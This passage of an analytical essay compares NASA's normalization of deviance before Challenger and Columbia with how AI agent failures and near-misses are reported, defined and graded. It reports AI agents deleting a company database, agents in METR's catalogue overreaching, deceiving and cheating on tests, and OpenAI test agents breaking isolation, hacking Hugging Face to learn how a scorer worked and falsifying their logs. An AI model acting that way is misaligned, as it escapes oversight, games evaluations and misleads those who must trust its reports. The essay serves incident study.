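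One attempted fix made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air into the joint to check that the rings sealed, and over time they raised the test pressure. The air blew holes in the putty that let gas reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. In the probability model, the stronger test may have lowered *q*, by catching rings that would not seal, but it raised *a*. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew about this trade-off and accepted it.

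On January 27, 1986, with a very cold night ahead, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger unless the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the rings' temperature on flight 51-C, the coldest so far and the one on which Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen the worst gas leakage. So even their cautious limit came from an earlier escape. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying inside the existing range of experience. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones.

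Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Robert Lund, the vice president who had first presented the recommendation, testified that contractors normally had to prove they were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues felt they had to prove the motor would fail. They couldn't, because most damaged joints had held. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

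### A safety factor of three

During the reviews for Challenger's last flight, officials noted that on flight 51-C gas had eroded a ring to a depth of only a third of its radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, objected that they had misused the term. A bridge has a safety factor of three if engineers design it to hold three times its expected load, in case of heavier traffic or flawed steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not meant to crack.

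The ratio would have been more reassuring if engineers had known how much erosion could vary. But it differed between flights and between joints for reasons nobody understood. Thiokol predicted erosion with a formula fitted to scattered data, and some of the data points lay at twice the predicted value. Feynman concluded that erosion of twice the prediction was reasonable from this scatter alone. On 51-B, a nozzle ring had already lost 1.9 times the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches. The calculation of that maximum had left out the most dangerous case. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not.

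The size of the margin also depended on which figures people compared. Mulloy told the Commission that the rings between segments had a margin of about two and a half times, because a test ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing and the worst erosion there had been 0.053 inches. The margin was that large only if erosion could get no worse. In earlier reviews, his team had compared the deepest cut they had then tested, 0.095 inches, with the predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, which left a margin of about 5%.

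The shuttle's safe returns were weak evidence of its safety. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 flights without a loss would have a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and would be almost certain if the managers were right, so it hardly favors either estimate. Even if the risk were 1 in 25, the failure rate in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, such a run would happen 38% of the time.

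### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the popular account that managers under pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. According to a summary of her book on the website Psych Safety, no one broke any rules, and the launch was a mistake by people who followed their organization's norms.

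The record supports much of her account. NASA stopped flights to repair faults that it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, and engineers discussed the O-rings openly for years. But NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody broke a rule. The damage also did not seem normal to everybody. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair work with the word "HELP!"

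These warnings became weaker as they moved up the hierarchy. After 51-C, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, it was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. A senior official could accept the risk in good faith because the people below had already accepted it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even when no one conceals anything.

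### Foam strikes before Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and seven more people died. Foam had struck shuttles since the first flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem between flights, although losing foam violated the design requirements. After a significant strike only months before Columbia's launch, they kept flying, partly to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

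After Challenger, NASA kept better records of faults, let engineers take part in every level of the launch reviews, and brought astronauts into management. But its safety offices still got their money from the programs they oversaw, and a new run of safe returns revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA also still did not fully understand why foam came off, so it had no firm basis for predicting how large the next piece would be.

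The foam strikes never surprised NASA as the first burned O-ring had. Designers had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so NASA classed the strikes as routine from the start. Vaughan suggests that this may explain why the foam strikes produced no series of worried memos like Boisjoly's. She also wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it.

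### Histories that begin with a disaster

Investigators opened NASA's files because seven people had died. They knew which part had failed and could pick out every memo about it. Engineers at the time saw those memos among reports on many other parts, since every mission had faults. Vaughan herself makes this point, and says that neither the erosion nor the foam looked as dangerous beforehand as it did afterwards. To judge whether Boisjoly's memo should have stopped the flights, we would want to know how many memos gave equally strong warnings about parts that never failed.

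Organizations that accept a recurring fault and never have a disaster are rarely investigated. Imagine 1,000 engineering programs, of which 200 accept a recurring fault and 800 fix theirs. Four programs in each group end in disaster. A historian who studies the eight disasters will find that half involved an accepted fault and can tell a persuasive story about each. Accepting the fault quadrupled the risk of disaster, from 0.5% to 2%, but the historian can't learn this from the disasters alone. Of the 200 programs that accepted a fault, 196 had no disaster.

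The space shuttle's main engines may show the same process without a disaster. Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its rules for certifying them. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the operating limit at 1,375 seconds, although the original rule would have allowed half that time. It also stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure unless it broke. Yet all three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman acknowledged that the cracks might have been only a maintenance problem, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped them.

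Some criticism of NASA does not depend on hindsight, because some of its reasoning was faulty given the information available at the time. The safety factor of three would have been a bad argument even if Challenger had landed safely, and so would the reasoning about temperature on the night before the launch. Managers selected flights by outcome, much as historians of disasters do. They compared only the flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no clear pattern, and left out the undamaged ones. By the Commission's count, the rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be a less than 1% chance that the seven flights with damage included all four of the coldest.

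### Which near-misses airlines learned from

A study of a whole industry avoids part of this problem because it includes the companies and years in which nothing terrible happened. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analyzed data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used Poisson regressions, which suit counts of rare events, and fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own record at other times. The result therefore can't be due to some airlines always being safer than others.

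Airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also became safer after near-misses, but only when the danger was obvious. For example, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before, but didn't look closely at planes that rolled on the runway when they should have been standing still.

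The study found that airlines failed to improve after the quieter near-misses. This fits the experiments in which a near-miss made people more careful only if it came with a reminder of the possible harm, but there are other explanations. Airlines may have less to learn from a plane that rolls a few feet than from a fire. Regulators may also have responded to the alarming events with new rules, in which case they did some of the learning. A failure to improve is also a weaker finding than the decline in standards that Vaughan described at NASA.

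Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* cites Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of decline. In March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The technique had worked before, but this time the plane crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. This is another case that people know about because it ended badly, so it is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

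Near-miss counts can mislead even when no accident has happened. In one month, a monitoring system at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions when two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, compared with six at Minneapolis-St. Paul. Madsen and his colleagues ask whether Atlanta is more dangerous or just better at handling planes close together. Georgetown University reports that near-collisions were 31% more frequent in Atlanta, but its own figures show a slightly lower rate there, with 8.3 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft compared with 9.3 at Minneapolis-St. Paul. There were too few events to show clearly which airport is worse.

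### Is the same thing happening with AI agents?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued on his blog, Embrace The Red, that the AI industry risks repeating NASA's mistake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applies Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents. He argues that system designers should not trust these models because they are unreliable. On this view, a company that lets an agent act without approval and loses nothing will find it easier to drop the next approval requirement too.

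The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, took up the argument because he worried about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and a model that reads the text follows them. He asked whether anyone would care about the weakness before a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm.

Rehberger cites the history of Challenger and the known unreliability of the models, and Willison adds that there has been no famous attack. This evidence makes a drift plausible, but it doesn't establish that standards have fallen. Establishing that would require records like NASA's, showing what a company first required of its agents, which violations it accepted, and whether it justified each new exception by the last. Many companies may never have written down a standard. Giving an agent too much freedom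 from the start is a different mistake from slowly relaxing a rule, and it resembles the foam case more than the O-ring case.

Agents have since caused at least one conspicuous loss, the 2026 deletion of PocketOS's database and backups. This supports Rehberger's general concern about relying on agents. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, since the company's own agent did the deleting, and a single loss can't show whether the company had lowered its standards beforehand. If companies behave like the airlines, they will now guard against deleted databases and give less attention to violations that have not yet caused much harm.

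A record of few incidents is also weaker evidence about attacks than about mechanical faults. Hot gas reached the O-rings whether or not anyone stood to gain, but an attacker chooses when to strike. If there have been few serious prompt injections, the defenses might work, or agents might not yet have controlled enough money or data to be worth attacking. In the second case, *a* will rise as companies give their agents more access, and the companies that have gone longest without an attack may give the most access.

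## How the result enters the grade of an AI failure

Anyone who wants to know whether companies are relaxing their standards for AI agents needs records of failures that did no harm, but few of these failures are publicly recorded. Before a failure counts in a statistic, someone has to notice and report it, the report has to fit a definition of an incident, and a grader has to score it. At any of these steps, a harmless result can lower the grade or keep the failure out of the record.

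### Noticing and reporting

People usually notice harm without looking for it. After the June deletion, customers would have asked what had happened to their orders. In March the shop was running again within the day, and if a script had restored the backup overnight, the staff might never have learned that the agent had deleted anything.

Automatic monitors catch some, but not all, of the failures that nobody complains about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People are less likely to report a failure that bothers nobody. Monitors can also raise many alerts, so companies give each one a severity level to decide who should look at it. An alert that seems harmless at that point may get no further attention, even if only luck prevented harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries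 routinely monitor for near-misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Outsiders often can't tell what an agent did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that incident reports rest largely on public data, which leave out the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and browser history. After serious harm, a court or regulator may demand those records. After a near-miss, the company can keep them private, and any public account will mostly report that no harm occurred.

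Companies also have reasons to stay silent. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer a report. A near-miss is especially easy to hide, since there may be no victim to report it. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports if they think a long list of incidents would make them look bad.

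Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare the collisions that happened with those that reached the public record. Companies that test these cars in California must report collisions to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news stories. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month and the database up to four incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Allowing a two-month delay for news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

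After the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none, but the number of incidents in the database rose because of the news coverage. This shows that a record based on news is a poor guide to how often these cars crash. Abraham and colleagues did not compare the injuries in crashes that made the news with those in crashes that didn't, so their finding doesn't show that crashes stay out of the news because they are harmless.

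### What counts as an incident

A reported failure still has to fit a definition. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so it can include near-misses. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. This includes harm to people's health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and violations of human rights or certain legal duties. The OECD's public monitor counts hazards, or potential dangers, separately, so a near-miss can appear there as a hazard.

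Legal definitions are mostly narrower. The table compares the definitions as Sidhu and colleagues quote them, and its last two columns show how the wording applies to the invented database deletions.

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | March deletion | June deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | No | Fits | Fits |
| OECD: incident | Yes | Doubtful | Probably fits |
| OECD: hazard | No | Probably fits | Already an incident |
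| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes, in nearly all cases | Does not fit | Unlikely to fit |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Yes, except for one kind of deception | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A breach may count without further injury, but the other kinds require actual harm. Because a disruption must be irreversible, luck can affect whether it counts. If an AI system shut down a regional power grid and engineers restored it only because a retired colleague remembered an old procedure, the disruption might not qualify. The reporting deadline also depends on the harm, with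 two days allowed for a disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, a loss of control that has the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

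Under this wording, stealing the weights of a dangerous model would not count as a critical safety incident if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with them, even though most of the danger would lie in what the thief did next. A model's lie to its developer about disabling a monitor could count as one even if nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, adopts the Californian definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The New York law applies from 2027, and neither state's law requires anyone to publish the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The European duty covers only systems the AI Act classes as high-risk and general-purpose models it classes as a systemic risk, so a small shop's coding agent would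 probably fall outside it. In November 2025, Wei and Heim described that duty as not yet implemented.

The two papers disagree about which places have such rules. Wei and Heim count the EU, California, China and South Korea, while Mengesha and colleagues say that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had them. The papers may disagree because they define an incident differently. The Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires companies to report illegal content, which need not involve an accident or a near-miss.

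### A scale on which almost everything is minor

Abraham and colleagues also looked at how severe the recorded failures of self-driving cars were. Of 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. Because 96% fell into the two lowest grades, the scale barely differentiated the incidents.

These ratings are poor evidence that graders dismiss failures that happened to do little harm. They come from a database field for an incident's overall impact on national security, which can be slight even when a crash is terrible. A Tesla on Autopilot killed its driver in 2016 and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but neither crash is rated substantial or severe. The three cases rated substantial are an incident involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software,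 and a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The scale ranks two fatal crashes below the allegations against Tesla, so it does not measure physical harm, and its low ratings cannot show that a lack of physical harm lowered them.

Many of the incidents may also have been minor by any reasonable standard. A low grade is a mistake only if the incident deserved a higher one, and determining that takes a separate assessment. American police and road engineers grade crashes on the KABCO scale, which runs from K for a death to O for property damage only. Grading the 75 incidents on that scale would test whether the ratings reflect actual severity. Testing for outcome bias would take an experiment more like the one with the anesthesiologists, in which different graders read the same incident with different endings.

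A few wrong ratings can distort a trend. Abraham and colleagues gave the four grades weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, and the 75 incidents total 180 points. If the two fatal crashes had been in the top grade, the total would have been about 275, with more than a third of it from those two crashes. The number of incidents per month showed no clear trend, while the weighted score seemed to rise slightly (*p* = 0.078). Because the score depends so heavily on a few ratings, that rise is weak evidence that incidents are becoming more serious.

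A more detailed scale can leave out near-misses too. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from MIT on 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, three for each of ten kinds of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one that a grader inferred from the available information. None of the three is specifically for harm that could have occurred but didn't, and the analysis treats a zero as no recorded severity. A near-miss could therefore get 30 zeros, like an event that was never dangerous.

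### Grading by conduct

METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced AI models, does not count damage in its grades. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, with 44 entries as of June 2026. METR scores each entry separately for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user.

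Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or attempts to shut the agent down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

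Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where agents cheated on test tasks. Cheating on a test harms nobody, so a definition that required actual harm would exclude all 18.

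The catalogue is a selection, so its totals are weak evidence of how common such behavior is. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 incidents come from reports Anthropic published about its own models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that publishes more will appear more often. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

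The March and June deletions differ in actual severity but get the same score for conduct. That score depends on what the agent knew. METR counts only deliberate acts, and the agent deleted the database because it misread an instruction. If it had also forgotten the rule about asking for confirmation, neither deletion would belong in the catalogue. If its written reasoning showed that it remembered the rule and ignored it, both would count as overreach. Both would get the lowest score for deception because the agent hid nothing. They would score higher if it had told the engineer that only test data were gone when it knew otherwise.

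Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* calls a session with a coding agent severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or consequential. Misbehavior is flagrant if it is blatant and persistent, or if it shows signs of malicious intent. It is consequential if it has significant results, such as destruction that is hard to reverse.

| Way of grading | March deletion | June deletion |
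|---|---|---|
| Actual severity | Minor | Major |
| Potential severity | At least major | At least major |
| Overreach, if the agent knew the rule | Some | The same |
| Overreach, if it had lost track of the rule | Not counted | Not counted |
| Deception | None | None |
| Flagrant or consequential | Probably not severe | Severe |

The combined rule gives the two deletions different grades because the June one was hard to reverse and the March one, thanks to the lucky backup, was not. The rule still protects against outcome bias when the conduct is flagrant, since a harmless result can't excuse it. Luck affects the grade only when the conduct is less than flagrant, as it is in many ordinary mistakes.

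### For and against grading by harm

The best reason to grade by harm is that other people can check the grade. An auditor can count missing orders, and a coroner can establish that someone died. Grading by conduct requires someone to decide what the agent knew, usually from the agent's reasoning, which only the company can see and which may not include everything that influenced the agent.

Grading failures by harm also makes it easier to compare AI with what it replaces. Abraham and colleagues calculate that self-driving cars have about 1.67 recorded incidents per million miles, while US vehicles overall have about 2.1 police-reported crashes. They warn against relying on this comparison, partly because the AI database includes near-misses and software faults that a human driver would never report to the police. Counting only injury crashes in both datasets would remove that problem.

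Grades based on actual harm are also hard to inflate. A safety researcher who wants attention, or a company that sells monitoring software, has a motive to grade a failure by an extreme worst case. Lawmakers have a similar reason to require actual harm before a company must file a report. The company needs to know when the requirement applies, and it is easier to tell whether someone died than whether someone could have died.

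The first argument against grading an AI failure by its result is that there has been little serious harm to learn from. The same model also often runs in thousands of companies at once. If it misreads an instruction at a company where a recent backup prevents any loss, the other companies still need to know before it happens to them. The first company's backup does not reduce their risk, which depends on the mistake and on their own backups.

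Harm can also take time to appear. Stolen weights or a hidden flaw in a program may do no damage for months, and a grade from the first week will be too low unless someone revises it. Harm is also a less objective measure than it looks when the damage is spread thinly. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news stories overrepresent sudden, dramatic events and underrepresent slow, diffuse ones.

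Grading by conduct also has a serious weakness. An agent that wipes out a hospital's records through an honest misunderstanding would score low for both overreach and deception, while one that lies about a trivial test could score high. The conduct grade is useful for deciding how far to trust an agent, but someone deciding what to protect first also needs the potential severity grade, which estimates how much harm the agent's honest mistakes could do. Potential severity is the easiest of the three grades to dispute, but it is the only one that would have ranked the March deletion near the top.

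### Language models as graders

Language models now do much of this work. Abraham and colleagues report that a tool based on one had sorted all 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database by October 2025. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a model reads the full record of an agent's work, lists the errors and gives each a severity score from 0 to 10. The record often shows how the task ended, so the model can see whether an error did damage. Its instructions are to separate benign cases from actual problems. This is sensible, but a model could take it to mean that a deletion followed by a successful restore is benign.

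No known study tests whether people or models show outcome bias when they grade AI incidents, so applying the psychology experiments to these grades is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for human graders, because experienced physicians showed the bias when they reviewed cases in their own field, but there is much less evidence to support it for models.

The closest evidence comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans and built a "digital twin" of each one. A twin is a language model, mainly GPT-4.1-mini, that is given a person's answers to hundreds of questions and predicts that person's answers to others. One of the held-back questions was a version of Baron and Hershey's story about a physician who decides to operate. The people rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed, although the successful operation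 was the riskier of the two, and they did so again when they answered the same question weeks later. The twins' ratings did not differ significantly between the two results, and all of them fell between "correct" and "clearly correct".

That could mean that the model was less biased than the people it imitated, but there are other explanations. If every answer is already near the top of the scale, a good result can't raise it much. The twins were also more favorable to medicine on a question about a risky vaccine, which about 45% of people but only 4% of twins refused. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins may trust the medical profession more than people do. The model's training data may also have included the well-known story or discussions of it. In any case, predicting survey answers about a surgeon is a different task from grading a failed agent against a list of criteria, and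 newer models may behave differently.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault in models that judge other models' answers. The fault, called "fallacy oversight", is the tendency to ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct. A judge with this fault would give full marks to a student who reached the right answer through two mistakes that canceled out. It might also approve of an agent that skipped a check and happened to cause no harm, but the two cases are different enough that this would need to be tested. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for hindsight bias, which checks whether a model's estimate moves toward the true value after the model has seen it, but a model could pass that test and still show outcome bias.

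Researchers could easily test a model for outcome bias directly. They could take a hundred incident reports, state the odds of harm in each, and write three versions of each report: one with a harmless ending, one with a harmful ending and one with no ending. The model would grade each version in a fresh session, so its earlier grades could not affect later ones, whereas Baron and Hershey's students could remember their earlier answers. Checking the model's grades only against those of human experts could miss the bias, because the experts might share it.

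### From grades to statistics

Once incidents are graded, people count them and may take gaps in the record as good news. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the main problems with raw counts, along with the difficulty of telling a more dangerous system from a more widely used one. When the evidence is too thin to estimate a harm even to within a factor of 100, they recommend leaving it unclassified, which at least avoids recording an unknown harm as zero.

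The choice of what to count also determines whether harmless failures are included. One case study examined how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. It measured the chatbot's conduct, so a bad reply counted even if the user came to no harm. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A count of deaths or injuries would have left out three of the 12, which were safety tests that had drawn such replies from a chatbot. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because one entry can describe a single conversation or a great many.

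Suppose that a company's agents fail 102 times in a year and that two of the failures do harm. Staff report both harmful failures. They notice half of the 100 harmless ones and report a fifth of those they notice, or ten. A database that accepts near-misses then holds 12 failures, of which 17% did harm, compared with 2% of all failures. A database that requires realized harm holds only the two harmful ones. In the probability model, both databases make *a*, the chance of a trigger, look too low and *q*, the chance that a trigger leads to harm, look too high, but the second distorts both estimates more.

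The two errors cancel out here, because both databases correctly show the year's two harmful failures. But the databases differ in how reliably they reveal a change in the failure rate. If the agents fail twice as often the next year, the company can expect four harmful failures, but there is a 24% chance that it will have two or fewer. Someone who sees only the harmful failures could easily conclude that nothing had got worse. The company can also expect 20 reports of harmless failures instead of ten, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is only about 1%. A record that includes near-misses would therefore almost certainly show the change, provided that staff still noticed and reported the same share of them.

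## AI failures of 2026 that stopped short of serious harm

Four AI failures of 2026 became public even though they did little or no harm. Those involved interpreted them differently, and some responded more cautiously than the experiments on near-misses would suggest.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

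*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account, which rests on four anonymous sources. An analyst in the Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up this conclusion in the usual format of a military intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

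The known harm was slight, since the military had only sent up aircraft and prepared a boarding needlessly. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot exceeded its instructions or hid anything, so the failure would rank high only if judged by the harm it could have caused.

The report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence work. When analysts had to write these reports themselves, a finished report was some evidence that someone had thought about its contents. Now that a chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, the format is much weaker evidence.

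The officials' second look was a barrier that worked, though late, if the military always re-examines the sources of a report before a boarding. If they looked again only because one official happened to have doubts, it was an unplanned catch, and the next false report may reach someone who has no doubts. CNN found that military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, so another command might not have made the same check. Even if the review was routine, a single success is weak evidence of its quality. A review that catches 95% of false reports would have been less than twice as likely to catch this one as a review that catches half of them.

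The report almost led to a boarding, though one of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war." A war would probably have required the boarding to turn violent or China to treat it as an attack, and then leaders on both sides to let the conflict grow. As with the interceptors at Volk Field in 1962, those remaining steps matter when judging how close the disaster was. They are less reassuring here because American forces were already fighting a war in the region.

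The American military said little in public. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the report originated, did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. A defense official did respond to the Spanish news agency Europa Press, according to its *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). He declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, but said the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and remains committed to rigorous verification and the responsible use of new technology.

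His answer would fit a resilient reading of the event, in which verification caught the mistake as it should. But he did not confirm that there had been a mistake, so he may not have been interpreting the event. On the day of CNN's story, President Trump said he was barring CNN and two other news organizations from the White House over what he called fake news. He did not say whether this story was a reason.

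Others read the event as a sign of vulnerability. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter from three senior Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asking for investigations by the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. The senators wanted to know whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. They also wrote that no circulated intelligence should contain AI-generated errors. In the probability model, they were asking to lower *a*, the chance of a trigger, rather than rely on a last-minute review to keep *q* low.

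*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the scholar Shen Yi, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The senators and the newspaper had political reasons to stress the danger, and the Pentagon had reasons to play it down, but these motives don't show how dangerous the failure was.

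The senators' letter became public within four days of CNN's story but months after the event, so the news report, rather than the near-miss, prompted the visible response. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, Iran. Because the military had carried out that strike, readers can't tell from the letter how the senators would have reacted to the canceled boarding alone.

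The Pentagon may have tightened its procedures in secret, but publicly it was pushing to adopt AI faster, under a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced in January. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, according to an official audit, the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February. This shortage came before the false report circulated, so it can't be evidence that the near-miss made anyone complacent, but it suggests that few people were available to write and enforce rules for checking AI's work.

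### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had fewer safeguards than its public products, and a research model that it did not intend to release was responsible for most of the attack.

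*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the event for METR. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack, 93% were among those 198.

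The agents soon worked out the answers to their tasks without doing what the test required. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had found the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents' conduct would rate poorly regardless of how much damage it caused. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against finding a solution. As of June, METR's catalogue contained no case of an agent effectively erasing the evidence in its logs. In July, agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

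The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Later they gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The break-in was therefore strictly an incident with limited harm, and a near-miss only in relation to what someone with the same access could have done, such as deleting data or tampering with models that other people download.

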